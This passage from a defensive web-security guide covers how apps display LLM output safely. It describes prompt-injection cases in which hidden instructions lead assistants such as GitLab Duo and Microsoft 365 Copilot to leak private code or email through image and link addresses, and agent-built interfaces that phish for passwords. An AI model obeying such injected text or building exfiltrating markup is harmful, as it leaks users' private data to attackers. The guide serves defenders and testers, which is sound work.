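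A flaw published in August 2026 contradicts the stronger claim. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-10032 Detail* (2026), an agent could give a button a link that began with `javascript:`, which makes a browser run the rest of the address as a script. A2UI's `openUrl` function passed the link to the browser without checking how it began, so when the user clicked the button, the script ran with the rights of the application's own page. The function was part of the Basic Catalog, which was on by default.

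The JSON in this attack is valid and the button comes from the approved catalog, but a field meant for an address contains a dangerous text value. In the record, the attacker is a "malicious agent", but an honest agent could send the same message if a prompt injection influenced its model. In a customer's own window, the result would be self-XSS. If the shop saved the interface and showed it again in the support console, a support worker might click the button.

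Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-10032* (2026) lists releases 0.9.0 to 0.10.1 of the `web_core` library as affected by the flaw. Google introduced the library in version 0.9 so that different browser renderers could share code. One fix can therefore protect all of them, but until then they may all have the same weakness.

Google describes the flaw as critical but scores it 6.1, or medium, under CVSS version 4.0. The score takes into account that the victim has to click and that nobody had reported an exploit, though one could be reported at any time. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-10032* (2026) also lists exploitation as "none". An operator whose support console displays saved A2UI buttons would be wise to treat the flaw as more serious than medium.

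The candidate specification for version 1.0, from A2UI (2025), requires that `openUrl` run only after a user action and forbids agents from calling it directly. This prevents an agent from opening pages unprompted, but the August attack relied on a click. A2UI's *Basic Catalog Implementation Guide v1.0* tells developers to pass the address to the device's normal link handler, which may open a website or another app, but doesn't tell them to check how the address begins. Developers who write their own version from the guide could repeat the mistake. Flutter's *Disallows launching "javascript:" URLs* records the necessary correction to the web link opener in Google's toolkit for building apps.

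A custom component can also reintroduce executable code. Google demonstrates an A2UI message that includes the complete HTML and JavaScript of a Pong game, which a special component runs in an isolated frame. This feature is deliberate, and the frame may contain the code safely, but the application still executes code it receives from an agent. The A2UI project says that such custom components put security "firmly in the developer's hands".

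A2UI has reserved keys as well. In version 1.0, a property can be a piece of text, a reference marked `@path` or a function call marked `@call`. The function `formatString` evaluates any expressions between `${` and `}` in a piece of text. Agents need these features to build useful interfaces, and they can call only the functions in the catalog. But if the shop inserts a customer's review into a string that `formatString` will process, it should first escape any such markers in the review, or an expression there could read other data in the interface. No public report describes such an attack; the risk follows from how the function works.

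The flaw can also be in the program around the interface. OpenClaw, an AI agent program, used A2UI on iPhones and let any page from the local network send requests to the agent. OSV's *GHSA-4p4f-fc8q-84m3* (2026) rates the flaw 6.9 (medium) and says that the demonstrated attack could not perform owner-only actions. A stricter catalog would not have helped, because the mistake was in which pages OpenClaw trusted.

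A2UI's claim is reasonable if it means that the format doesn't require the client to run code from the model. It is wrong as a promise about a finished application, because approved components are programs that process the model's values, and any of them can contain a sink.

### Valid interfaces that mislead people

Even with flawless components, a model can assemble a harmful interface. It can write false text, such as a claim that the shop has changed its bank account. It can also build a form, and A2UI's text field has a variant that hides what the user types, like a password box. An attacker who influences the model might use this to ask customers to "confirm" their password inside the shop's real page.

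The password would normally go to the shop's own agent. That limits the theft, but it could still end up in a log or in the model's input, where a later instruction might extract the password. If the agent belongs to another company, which A2UI explicitly supports, the password leaves the shop. The simplest precaution is to leave password fields out of the catalog and handle every login on a separate page.

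In *AegisUI*, Uddin and Hajira (2026) studied interfaces of this sort, which pass every schema check but deceive the user. Their examples include a payment form with an added password field, an "Approve" button that deletes an account, and a dashboard chart that displays an internal salary field instead of the intended statistics. They generated 3,000 harmless interface descriptions and 1,000 malicious ones, then trained three programs to tell them apart using 18 measurements, such as the number of components or sensitive words. The table shows the results on 600 harmless and 200 malicious test descriptions.

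| Detector | What it learned from | Attacks caught, out of 200 | False alarms, out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Labelled attacks and harmless examples | 148 | 3 |
| Autoencoder | Harmless examples only | 147 | 39 |
| Isolation forest | Unlabelled examples | 87 | 28 |

The best detector missed about a quarter of the attacks. Buttons with misleading labels were the hardest to detect, even though one of the 18 measurements was meant to catch harmless labels on risky actions. The researchers used data from their own templates and had no traffic from a real agent system, so performance against inventive attackers could well be worse.

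Detection may be useful as an alarm, but a shop can prevent some of these attacks. If developers write one label for each action, the model cannot put "View invoice" on a button that deletes an account. If the server never sends salary data to people who may not see it, no chart can display it. False text is harder to prevent, because the shop wants the assistant to write freely.

### A product card, field by field

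Suppose a customer of the clothing shop wants to exchange an earlier order for the Alder jacket. The model returns this card, and the shop's schema accepts it:

```json
{
  "type": "product_card",
  "product_id": "ALDER-01",
  "title": "Alder jacket",
  "summary": "The Alder is <b>waterproof</b>.",
  "image": "/images/alder.jpg",
  "link": "/products/alder",
  "price": 120,
  "discount_percent": 10,
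  "order_id": "48213",
  "button": {
    "label": "Exchange my order",
    "action": "start_exchange"
  }
}
```

Only the bold tag looks out of place, and it is harmless. Yet nearly every field could cause trouble with a different value.

| Field | What could go wrong | What the shop should do |
|---|---|---|
| `type` | The page chooses a component that the developers didn't intend | Accept only a fixed list of card types |
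| `product_id` | The product doesn't exist or isn't on sale | Look it up in the catalogue |
| `title` | Markup, or the wrong name | Use the catalogue's name and insert it as plain text |
| `summary` | Markup, or a false statement | Limit the length and insert it as plain text |
| `image` | The customer's browser contacts an outside server | Build the address from the checked product number |
| `link` | A script or a hostile website | Build the address from the checked product number |
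| `price` | The customer sees or pays the wrong price | Read it from the database |
| `discount_percent` | The customer gets a discount without being entitled to it | Calculate it from the customer's account |
| `order_id` | The exchange affects somebody else's order | Check on the server that the order belongs to the logged-in customer |
| `button.label` | The label hides what the button does | Use the developers' label for that action |
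| `button.action` | The button performs a forbidden action | Accept only a fixed list, and ask the customer to confirm |

A summary inserted as plain text can still be false, so the page could show the catalogue's own specifications beside it.

Some shops need the model to choose links, for example to articles about caring for waterproof fabric. Their code should parse each address with a standard library and accept only HTTPS addresses on approved sites. Searching the address for `javascript` isn't enough, because browsers tolerate unusual spellings. Addresses that begin with a slash also need checking, because one that begins with two slashes can lead to a different website.

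The table also shows that the model didn't need to supply most of these fields. The shop can ask for a smaller object:

```json
{
  "product_id": "ALDER-01",
  "summary": "The Alder is waterproof.",
  "action": "start_exchange"
}
```

The server looks up the name, picture, link and price, and works out any discount. The customer picks the order from a list of their own orders, so the model never handles an order number. Someone who manipulates the model can still make it recommend the wrong jacket or describe a jacket falsely, but they can no longer set a price.

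The server has to repeat the permission check when the customer presses the button. Customers can change any request their own browser sends, so the request that arrives may not match what the server checked when the page drew the card.

The support console should also show saved cards without working buttons and require support agents to start an exchange from the order page. Otherwise, when an agent opens the conversation, the console may draw the same card with the same button. Agents are allowed to change any customer's order, so a check of the agent's permissions would succeed even if the order number were wrong.

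## Displaying HTML and Markdown from a model safely

In the smaller product card, the model still writes one piece of free text, the summary. Developers have four main ways to display such text, from safest to most permissive: plain text, Markdown with a short list of permitted features, sanitised HTML, and complete HTML in an isolated frame. Each step gives the model more control over the page and leaves developers more to get right, so a shop should choose the first one that meets its needs.

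### Plain text

Plain text is safest because the browser never looks for tags in it. If the server builds the page, it needs output encoding. For text between two tags, OWASP's *Cross Site Scripting Prevention Cheat Sheet* lists five characters to replace: the ampersand, the two angle brackets, and the double and single quotation marks. An encoder would process the customer's bold word like this:

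| Model's text | Encoder's output | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `<` | `&lt;` | A left bracket can start a tag |
| `b` | `b` | Letters are harmless |
| `>` | `&gt;` | A right bracket can end a tag |
| `waterproof` | `waterproof` | Letters are harmless |
| `<` | `&lt;` | A left bracket can start a tag |
| `/b` | `/b` | The slash has no effect without a live bracket before it |
| `>` | `&gt;` | A right bracket can end a tag |

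The browser finds no tag in the result, `&lt;b&gt;waterproof&lt;/b&gt;`. The encoder has to replace ampersands first, because replacing them last would turn `&lt;` into `&amp;lt;`, and the customer would see `&lt;` instead of a bracket.

A script that inserts the reply with `textContent` doesn't need to encode it first, and doing so would again show the customer the codes. Many web frameworks encode text automatically but have features that bypass this protection. React's is called `dangerouslySetInnerHTML`, a name that makes it easy for a reviewer to find.

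With plain text, the shop loses bold type, lists and clickable links. A model that usually writes Markdown will also fill the window with asterisks. The system prompt can ask for ordinary prose, and if the model still writes Markdown, the reply will look untidy but do no harm. Plain text fails as a protection when developers forget to apply it on one of the screens that show the reply, or use the wrong encoding for the place where the text goes.

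### Encoding for each place

Browsers parse page text, attributes, addresses and scripts by different rules, so each needs its own protection.

| Where the shop puts the text | What could go wrong | Protection | The bold tag afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between two tags | A bracket starts a new tag | HTML encoding | `&lt;b&gt;waterproof&lt;/b&gt;` |
| In an attribute, such as a picture's title | A quotation mark ends the value, and the rest becomes new attributes | Quotation marks around the value, and attribute encoding | `&lt;b&gt;waterproof&lt;/b&gt;` |
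| In an address, as a search term | A character such as `&` starts another value | Percent encoding of the search term | `%3Cb%3Ewaterproof%3C%2Fb%3E` |
| In a script, as a piece of text | A quotation mark ends the text, or a closing script tag ends the script | An encoder made for scripts inside HTML | `\u003Cb\u003Ewaterproof\u003C/b\u003E` |

Attribute values need quotation marks because a space ends an unquoted value. For an address inside a link, the code needs to percent-encode the search term, then attribute-encode the whole address. Neither encoding blocks an address that the model supplies in full and begins with `javascript:`, so the code then needs the same checks as the links on the product card. The current version of React blocks such addresses in links, but OWASP says developers should still validate them.

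No encoder makes text safe everywhere on a page. For example, a browser decodes the HTML codes in an event handler before it runs the contents as JavaScript, so HTML encoding doesn't stop injected code from running there. Developers should keep the model's text out of event handlers.

OWASP's *C4*, an older guide, recommends encoding untrusted text "at the last moment" before it enters the page, because the context is certain only at that point.

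Cleaning the customer's message can't replace this. OWASP describes a customer who puts a script in the address field of one application, then calls customer service about a bill. A second application reads the address from a shared database and displays it to the support worker. A filter on the second application's incoming requests misses the script because it was never in those requests. Filtering a chatbot's input leaves the same gap, because a tag may first appear in the model's reply.

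An input filter also runs before the text's destination is known. If it encodes the surname O'Hara and the page encodes it again, the customer may see `O\'Hara`. OWASP warns that after enough such mistakes, a company may add exceptions to the filter or turn it off. Input checks work better for values with a fixed form, such as an order number that should contain only digits.

### Restricted Markdown

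If the shop wants bold type and lists, it can convert the model's Markdown to a handful of HTML tags. Somebody then has to maintain the converter and decide whether to allow each feature. Developers may not realise that standard Markdown also permits raw HTML. markdown-it-py's *Security* explains that the converter follows the standard by default and lets arbitrary tags through. Letting raw HTML through caused the stored XSS that Escape found in two companies' chats.

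Developers can either turn off HTML in the converter or sanitise its output. Turning it off is simpler. By default, the Markdown renderer from TanStack, a maker of open-source web tools, escapes raw HTML and removes addresses that would run a script. With HTML off, the customer who asks for "waterproof" in bold still gets bold type if the model uses asterisks, but sees the tag itself if the model uses HTML.

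With HTML off, the remaining danger is in images and links. TanStack leaves it to each application to decide which outside addresses to allow.

### How an image address carries data away

A Markdown image includes an address, and the browser normally requests the image from that address to display it. The address can contain extra text, which the receiving server can log. For example, if the address ends in `photo.png?size=medium`, the server's owner can see that someone requested the medium size. An attacker can use prompt injection to get the model to put private text there instead. No script runs, so a check for scripts won't detect the attack.

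Customers have no reason to steal their own conversations, so this matters most with indirect injection. For example, a product review might contain a hidden instruction telling the model to put the reader's delivery address in an image URL.

ChatGPT had this weakness for a long time. Willison (2023) reported in *21st December 2023* that OpenAI's first countermeasure made the page check whether an image was safe before displaying it. He found the fix "a bit weird" because OpenAI had not simply blocked images from other sites.

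A link can carry the same data, but somebody has to click it. Embrace The Red's *AWS Fixes Data Exfiltration Attack Angle in Amazon Q for Business* describes an attack on an assistant that Amazon had just released as a preview. An uploaded text file contained instructions for the model to write a link labelled "Sign In", with a summary of the user's messages in its address. Amazon replaced addresses in replies with the words "URL not displayed". It deployed the fix worldwide on 29 December 2023, 25 days after the report. Microsoft's 365 Chat already removed addresses in much the same way.

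Some chat programs, such as Slack and Discord, fetch each link in a message to show a title and picture, even if nobody clicks it. PromptArmor, a security company, points out that such a preview sends the same type of request as a click. Willison (2024), in *21st August 2024*, passes on the advice that a Slack application can turn off previews for the messages it posts. An operator whose assistant answers through such a program should treat links as seriously as images unless previews are off.

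#### Blocking, allowlisting and proxying

Blocking removes images and either removes links or shows them as plain text. It is the most reliable choice, but customers can no longer click a link to a washing guide.

Allowlisting permits only addresses on approved sites. It fails if an approved site forwards requests to other sites. The security company Tenable (2025) found that ChatGPT's address check always trusted bing.com. Bing's search results used bing.com links that redirected to other websites, so the researchers could get past the check with a site of their own that Bing had indexed. A shop is safer with a list that contains only its own image server, provided the server doesn't redirect requests.

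The shop's server can act as an image proxy, fetching the picture and passing it to the browser, which hides the customer's IP address from the outside server. markstream-vue's *Security*, the documentation for a Markdown renderer, suggests an image proxy for applications that must not make requests to third parties. But the proxy still requests the URL that the model wrote, so any private text in the URL reaches the attacker. To stop the leak, the proxy has to reject URLs that the model could have made up, for instance by accepting only pictures in the shop's catalogue.

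Renderers made for AI output may leave it to the developer to decide whether to restrict links and images. The "safe" setting in markstream-vue still allows ordinary links and images. Streamdown can restrict both to approved addresses but allows all of them by default. With their default settings, both renderers protect against scripts but not against leaks through links and images.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that requesting an address also sends the website any text the address contains. According to Gend's *AI agent link safety*, a consultancy's summary, ChatGPT loads an address automatically only if that exact address is already public in an independent index of the web. An address the model has just built from a private conversation shouldn't be in the index. For other addresses, the user may see a warning and can choose whether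 to continue. Stan Ventures reports that OpenAI considered relying on a list of well-known sites but decided that redirects left too many gaps.

The exact-address check can still let a little data leak. An attacker could publish one page for each letter of the alphabet, then have the model visit them in an order that spells out a secret. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests preventing repeat visits to the same address within a session, which would make this harder. It also warns that some OpenAI developers might not know about the check and might leave it out of new features.

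A shop can do the exact-address check more easily than OpenAI can because it has a complete list of its own pages. Warnings are a weaker substitute because customers may not spot the problem. Streamdown's *Link Safety* dialog shows the full address before a link opens, but customers may not recognise their own data if the model has encoded it as random-looking letters.

### Sanitised HTML

Some assistants need tables, figures or other layouts that restricted Markdown can't produce. Developers can let these assistants write HTML and pass it through a sanitiser, which removes scripts and event handlers but keeps the permitted formatting. OWASP recommends the DOMPurify library and tells developers to update it regularly because researchers keep finding ways around sanitisers.

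Sanitisation can also fail if other code changes the HTML afterwards, or if the browser parses it differently from the sanitiser. web.dev's *Safe DOM manipulation with the Sanitizer API* explains the second problem. DOMPurify parses the HTML and normally returns a string, which the browser parses again when the page assigns it to `innerHTML`. If the two results differ, the page may contain a dangerous element that the sanitiser did not check. The Sanitizer API, which is built into the browser, is designed to avoid the second parse.

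The most common mistake may be a list of allowed HTML that is too broad. GitLab Duo, an AI assistant on a website where programmers store and review code, used DOMPurify to sanitize HTML but still leaked private code. Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* describes how the company's researchers hid instructions in a public project. The instructions worked in comments, descriptions and source code, and white text made some of them invisible to people.

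When a user asked Duo about the public code, the model followed the hidden instructions. Duo could read everything the user could, so the model collected code from one of the user's private projects, encoded it and put it in an image address. DOMPurify would have removed a script, but by default it allows images, links and forms. When the user's browser tried to load the image, it sent the private code to the researchers' server.

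Legit Security reported the problem in February 2025, and GitLab stopped Duo from displaying images and forms that pointed outside gitlab.com. GitLab also said it had fixed the prompt injection.

Legit Security blames the leak partly on streaming, in which a page shows an answer while the model is still writing it. Its researchers noticed a word changing style partway through an answer and inferred that the page was converting incomplete Markdown. This may explain why the page treated the image tag as HTML and not as a code sample. But DOMPurify's default settings would also have allowed the image in a finished answer, so waiting for the full answer before converting it might not have prevented the leak. GitLab's restriction on outside addresses dealt with the leak more directly.

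Developers could easily repeat the mistake by copying the example code in Chrome for Developers' *Built-in AI APIs* (2026), which permits image and link addresses without limiting where they lead. They would have to add that restriction themselves.

### Answers that arrive in pieces

Streaming was central to an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search, an assistant that searches a company's emails, calendars and files. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), by the security company that found the flaw, describes these steps:

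1. The attacker sends an employee a link to Microsoft's real website. The link has a field for a search term, but the attacker has filled it with instructions, which Copilot follows when the page opens.
2. Copilot finds an email and begins an answer that contains an image tag with the email's title in the address.
3. The browser interprets the tag while the answer is still arriving, and requests the image.
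4. When the answer is complete, Microsoft's safeguard puts it in a code block, which would display the tag as text. The request has already left.

Security engineers call this a race condition because the result depends on which of two operations happens first. The attack also had to get past the page's Content Security Policy (CSP), a rule sent with a web page that tells the browser which scripts, images and connections to allow. Microsoft's policy blocked images from the attacker's server but allowed them from bing.com. Bing has a search function that fetches a picture from any address it is given, which in effect made it an open image proxy. The browser contacted Bing, and Bing's server then contacted the attacker's.

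The published instructions extract only an email title, but in Varonis's example that title contains a security code. Varonis says the same method could reach meeting details and files. Hiding cookies from scripts would not have stopped the attack, because no script ran and the attacker needed no cookie.

According to The Next Web, Microsoft assigned the flaw the number CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June 2026 and rated it critical. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) gives lower CVSS scores, 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft has fixed the flaw on its own servers. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* says there were no reports of criminals using it.

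Copilot Search is a tool for employees, but a customer-service chatbot could have the same weaknesses. For instance, some shops might let a link open the chat with a question already filled in. If the assistant answers that question automatically, a stranger can use such a link to choose what the customer's assistant receives.

#### Cleaning a stream

Plain text is easy to stream safely. Chrome for Developers' *Best practices to render streamed LLM responses* (2025) recommends `append()`, which adds each new piece as text without parsing it as HTML.

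When Markdown or HTML arrives in pieces, the page has to check all the text received so far rather than each piece separately, because a tag can be split between two pieces. For example, `<` might arrive in one piece and `b>` in the next. Chrome's 2025 guidance also says to stop displaying the answer as soon as the sanitiser removes anything.

However, the code that accompanies this advice sanitises the Markdown before converting it to HTML. An image in Markdown contains no HTML tag, so DOMPurify treats it as ordinary text, and the converter creates the image after the check.

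Chrome for Developers' 2026 example reverses the order. The converter builds the HTML off screen, and the page displays it only after sanitisation. This is better, but a browser can start loading an image as soon as a script creates it and gives it an address, even before the image is on the page. The converter should therefore check each address before it creates the image. Developers can confirm that this works by watching the browser's network log while an answer arrives.

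An easier solution is to hold the answer on the server until it is complete, then clean it there. The customer has to wait, but not for long, because replies about jackets are short. Shopify's assistant already holds back incomplete Markdown so that users don't see half-finished formatting, and a developer could add a security check at the same point.

### Full HTML in a sandboxed frame

When an assistant builds web pages or small games, its output needs scripts, so a sanitiser would break it. Developers can instead isolate the output in an inline frame with the `sandbox` attribute. The frame starts with very few permissions, and the developer adds back the ones the output needs.

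The `allow-scripts` permission lets scripts run in the frame. Browsers use a page's origin (its protocol, host name and port) to decide which pages may read each other's data. Without the `allow-same-origin` permission, the browser treats the frame's content as a separate origin, so its scripts can't read the shop's page or its cookies.

It's also best to serve the content from a separate domain. If the file were on the shop's domain, an attacker could send a customer its address, and the script would run outside the frame with the same access as the shop's own scripts. Giving the frame both `allow-scripts` and `allow-same-origin` is also dangerous when its content comes from the shop's origin, because a script inside can then remove the sandbox.

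An isolated frame can still show a fake login form, and a script inside it can send any data the shop has put there to other servers. OpenAI says the sandbox for Canvas, the part of ChatGPT that can build working applications, also detects unexpected communications and asks for the user's consent.

This option requires a second domain and usually a way for the frame and the page to exchange messages. The page has to treat messages from the frame as untrusted. This setup is far too much work for a product card, which the shop can build from its own approved components.

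### What CSP, cookie settings and separate origins can stop

Developers occasionally forget to encode a reply, and a strict CSP is the most useful way to limit what an attacker can do when that happens. It can block scripts written directly in the page, including the error handler in the Lenovo attack. But many sites have such scripts of their own and allow them with the `unsafe-inline` setting, which also lets the attacker's handler run.

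A CSP can also restrict images, connections and forms, but developers have to set the rule for forms separately because the general default does not cover them. Trusted Types makes the browser reject ordinary text at sinks such as `innerHTML` unless it has passed through code that the developers approved. OWASP says Trusted Types eliminates whole classes of DOM-based XSS, but recommends it specifically for Chromium-based browsers.

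The cookie setting `HttpOnly` prevents scripts from reading a cookie, but an injected script can still use the victim's login. Salesforce's *Secure Coding Cross Site Scripting* warns that a script can submit transactions as the user. In a support console, it could open customer records and copy them. The `Secure` and `SameSite` settings do little to stop this, because `Secure` only restricts the cookie to encrypted connections and `SameSite` only limits when it is sent with requests from other websites, while the injected script runs on the site itself.

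Separate origins prevent a script in one part of a company's website from reading another part. The shop could put its chat window in a frame with its own origin, separate from the account page's. This doesn't protect a support agent whose console renders the saved reply, because the script then runs in the console's origin. The console could show transcripts in a sandboxed frame without permission to run scripts. Developers should also avoid cookies that cover every subdomain, because they give several parts of the website the same login.

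The table applies these measures to an attack like the one on Lenovo.

| Step in the theft | What can stop it | What may still work |
|---|---|---|
| The page parses the reply as HTML | Output encoding | The same attack on a screen without encoding |
| The image's error handler runs | Sanitisation, or a CSP that blocks scripts written in the page | An image or link with private data in its address |
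| The script reads the session cookie | `HttpOnly` | Actions through the victim's login |
| The browser sends the cookie to the attacker | A CSP that restricts images, connections and forms | Approved sites that forward requests, or a script that moves the whole page to another address |
| The attacker logs in with the cookie | A second proof of identity that the server demands for each important action | Reading data that needs no second proof |

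Only the first measure stops the attack before the browser treats any of the model's text as HTML.

### How good is Cybernews's advice?

After the Lenovo attack, Cybernews recommended strictly checking both input and output, setting a content security policy (CSP), keeping scripts in external files, sanitizing content before storing it and granting minimal permissions. The advice on output matters most, but the shop also has to control which URLs the output can use. Stripping "embedded code" is not enough, since the image that leaked GitLab users' data contained no code.

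Keeping scripts in external files helps because it lets a site use a Content Security Policy (CSP) that blocks all scripts written in the page. Without the CSP, a rule requiring external files affects only the company's own programmers, and an attacker's event handler will still run.

Cleaning replies before storage may be a useful stopgap for a support console that the company can't repair quickly, but it can't replace encoding them on each screen.

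The weakest advice is to allow only certain characters in customers' messages. This doesn't catch tags that the model writes itself, and banning apostrophes and angle brackets would stop a customer named O'Hara from typing his name and others from asking for jackets "<£100".

Minimal permissions still help if every display control fails. If support agents can open only the conversations assigned to them, a script running in an agent's console can't use that agent's login to read any others.

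## Testing a deployment and rating what the tests find

Any of these protections can be missing from a single screen, so someone has to test the running system. The tester asks the assistant for formatted text and follows the reply everywhere it goes. The tester also sends fixed text containing markup directly to each screen, bypassing the model.

### Permission and a harmless marker

The tester needs written permission that names the systems, accounts and dates. If another company supplies the chat window or the support console, that company has to agree too. The tester should ask for two customer accounts and one support account, all containing only invented data, to check without involving real customers whether one person's markup reaches another person's screen.

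The test text, or marker, can be a bold tag around a made-up word, such as `<b>alder-7319</b>`. Bold type is harmless, and the made-up word lets the tester search logs, tickets and databases for copies. Using a new number for each attempt shows which request produced each copy.

Testers can learn a lot about an application's filtering from harmless text. Before running any script in their bank's assistant, Positive Security's testers tried an ordinary beneficiary name, a bare image tag and an image tag with an invented event handler that no browser recognises. The invented handler came through intact, which showed that the application did not restrict attributes to an approved list. A tester working for the operator can stop there, because the developers can check the code for the rest.

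### Following the marker to every screen

1. In a new conversation, ask about the Alder jacket and request the marker word in bold as HTML. In later conversations, describe the tag in words, paste it in for the model to repeat, ask for it inside a JSON field, or ask for several formats in one answer, as the Lenovo prompt did.
2. Save the raw reply as it leaves the model, before any page processes it.
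3. Look at the reply in the chat window, then reload the conversation and look again.
4. Ask for a human and open the conversation from the test support account, since a support agent was the more valuable target in the Lenovo case.
5. Check the other destinations on the map, including e-mails, PDFs and any program that processes the conversations overnight.

The tester uses the browser's developer tools to check whether a word is bold because of an HTML element or for some other reason, then compares the raw reply with what appears on screen.

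| Raw reply | What the screen shows | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| `<b>alder-7319</b>` | The word in bold | The page interprets HTML from the model |
| `<b>alder-7319</b>` | The tag as text | This screen escapes the tag |
| `**alder-7319**` | The word in bold | The page converts Markdown, and its handling of HTML is still unknown |
| `&lt;b&gt;alder-7319&lt;/b&gt;` | `<b>alder-7319</b>` | The model encoded the tag and the page decoded it, so the page parses HTML or Markdown |
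| No markup | The plain word | The model did not write the tag, and the page is still untested |

The fourth result is easy to mistake for a safe page. Positive Security found that the bank's assistant returned complicated markup in encoded form more often than simple markup. The model seems to have done the encoding, because the page rendered other tags. A tester who tried only one complicated tag might have concluded that the page escaped everything.

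### Testing the screen without the model

Developers can avoid this uncertainty by giving the page a reply they wrote themselves. In the clothing shop, an automated test for the chat window might look like this:

```js
const reply = 'The jacket is <b>waterproof</b>.';
showReply(chatWindow, reply);
assert(chatWindow.querySelector('b') === null);
assert(chatWindow.textContent.includes(reply));
```

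`showReply` stands for the shop's own function that inserts a reply. The third line checks that the browser created no bold element, and the fourth checks that the customer can see the whole reply, including the tag. If the function uses `innerHTML`, both checks fail.

The tester can check a support console supplied by another company, even without access to its code, by saving the same reply in the history of a test conversation and opening it from the test support account. The set of fixed replies should also include a quotation mark, a tag split between two streamed pieces, and an image on a test server that the shop controls, so that the shop can check the server's log for requests. Destinations that don't interpret HTML need their own harmless text, such as the surname O'Hara for a database search.

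When a test uses a fixed reply, one failure proves a flaw. A pass remains valid until someone changes the code, a library or the browser, and developers can repeat the test automatically with every change. A pass covers only the text in the test. This hardly matters for a page that uses `textContent`, but a sanitiser must be tested on many more examples and may still let through something nobody thought to include.

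After the bank's fix, Positive Security retested through the assistant and reported that replies "now seemingly always" arrived encoded. A tester who has to go through a model can't be much more certain than that. The bank's developers could have checked conclusively by using a fixed reply in place of the model's output.

### What garak, PyRIT and Spikee contribute

Three open-source tools can automate the requests to the model. None of them replaces a look at the support console.

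garak is a scanner that sends a model many prompts, collects several replies to each and searches the replies with programs called detectors. The web-injection prompts documented by garak try to make the model write script tags, links that run a script when someone clicks them, and Markdown images that carry private text in their addresses. The detectors listed by garak examine only the text of the reply. The basic image detector, for example, looks for a Markdown image with a full web address and a value after the question mark, so it would miss the same image written as an HTML tag. A hit means that the model wrote the markup, and the tester still has to find out what the page does with it.

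PyRIT is Microsoft's toolkit for testing AI systems by attacking them. *True/False Scorers* describes its ready-made checks for scripts, SQL, shell commands, file paths and Markdown links or images in a model's output. These checks run on the tester's computer without calling a model, so they are fast enough to use after every code change. The script check ignores a harmless paragraph tag in Microsoft's example and would probably ignore the shop's bold marker too. The tester should therefore add a pattern for the marker, but a custom list of patterns replaces the default list.

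Both tools still file these checks under LLM02, the category's number in OWASP's 2023 list, which can confuse readers who know a later edition.

Spikee is the most convenient of the three for testing a finished application. Reversec Labs' *Simple Prompt Injection Kit for Evaluation and Exploitation* points out that a tester usually controls only the user's message or a document, and Spikee can generate just that part. The tester writes a short program that sends the message to the application and returns the response. The same program could open the support console in an automated browser and return what appears there. Spikee can search the result for a marker without a second model.

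WithSecure Labs' *Spikee* recommends a small set of prompts for one realistic scenario over thousands of generic ones, which would be "costly, slow, and inefficient". By default, the Spikee tool sends each prompt only once. The tester can allow more attempts, but the tool stops at the first success, so its results don't show how often a prompt works.

Escape's commercial scanner also covers template engines. According to Escape's *Injection*, the scanner asks the model to repeat a template expression that multiplies seven by seven, then looks for signs that something evaluated it. An answer of 49 is not proof that a template engine did so, because the model can do the multiplication itself. Comparing the model's raw reply with the finished page shows which program did it.

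#### Deciding what counts as a hit

Different detectors can produce different results from the same model replies. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) ran 25 of garak's attack categories against three models. They scored the same replies with garak's own detectors and with another language model as a judge. The two methods disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 categories, and on more than half in six. Reported success rates could vary by up to 33% in either direction, depending on the scoring method.

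PyRIT's developers also moved towards judges. Song (2026) explains in *Scoring Scorers* that the project started with simple string matching, such as looking for the word "Sorry" to detect a refusal, but this did not scale to more complex attacks. String matching is still more reliable than a judge, and takes less compute, when the test only has to find a made-up word inside a bold tag.

A judge can interpret a reply correctly and still score it wrongly. Suppose the model replies, "Sorry, I can't write `<b>alder-7319</b>` here." A judge would probably call this a refusal, but a page that renders HTML would show the word in bold. In a test for format-switching prompt injection, any reply with a live tag counts as a hit, whatever the rest of the reply means.

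### How many attempts are enough

Suppose the shop's model writes the marker tag in 5% of attempts. The chance that the tag never appears in *n* attempts is 0.95ⁿ, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That chance is 64% for 20 attempts and 95% for 60. The table gives it for other rates.

| How often the model writes the tag | 20 attempts | 60 attempts | 100 attempts | 300 attempts |
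|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 64% | 95% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 18% | 45% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 6% | 10% | 26% |

Suppose a tester makes 60 attempts and never sees the tag. If the true rate were 5%, about one in 20 such tests would still find nothing, so the result can't confidently exclude a rate just under 5%. At a 5% rate, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

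After *n* attempts without a hit, the highest success rate still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level is roughly 3 divided by *n*. After 300 attempts, that is 1%, and at that rate an attacker who also makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. More testing lowers the rate that the tester can exclude, but however long the test, a clean result can't rule out a rate that gives an attacker who makes the same number of attempts a 95% chance of success.

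AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records a scan in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b passed all 256 checks in one of garak's tests for Markdown images that leak data. If each check had the same chance of failing, this score would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1.2%. At that rate, there would be a 69% chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeded. Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 passed 175 of 256 checks in the same test (AVID, 2026). The difference is relevant to a choice between the two models, but it doesn't show whether a chatbot built on either one is safe, because the test involved no web page.

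These calculations assume that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. The tester should start a new conversation for each attempt to come close to this. A real attacker will vary the wording and, after finding one that works, will probably succeed more often than calculated.

An average across prompts can hide one that works every time. Suppose a tester sends five prompts five times each and gets five hits out of 25, a rate of 20%. Each prompt may have worked once, or one prompt may have worked every time and the others never. garak's *Reporting* describes a measure called hit@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts with the same prompt succeeds, averaged over all prompts. Hit@5 is 100% in the first case but only 20% in the second, even though an attacker who knows the working prompt would succeed every time. The tester should also look at the results for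 the most successful prompt.

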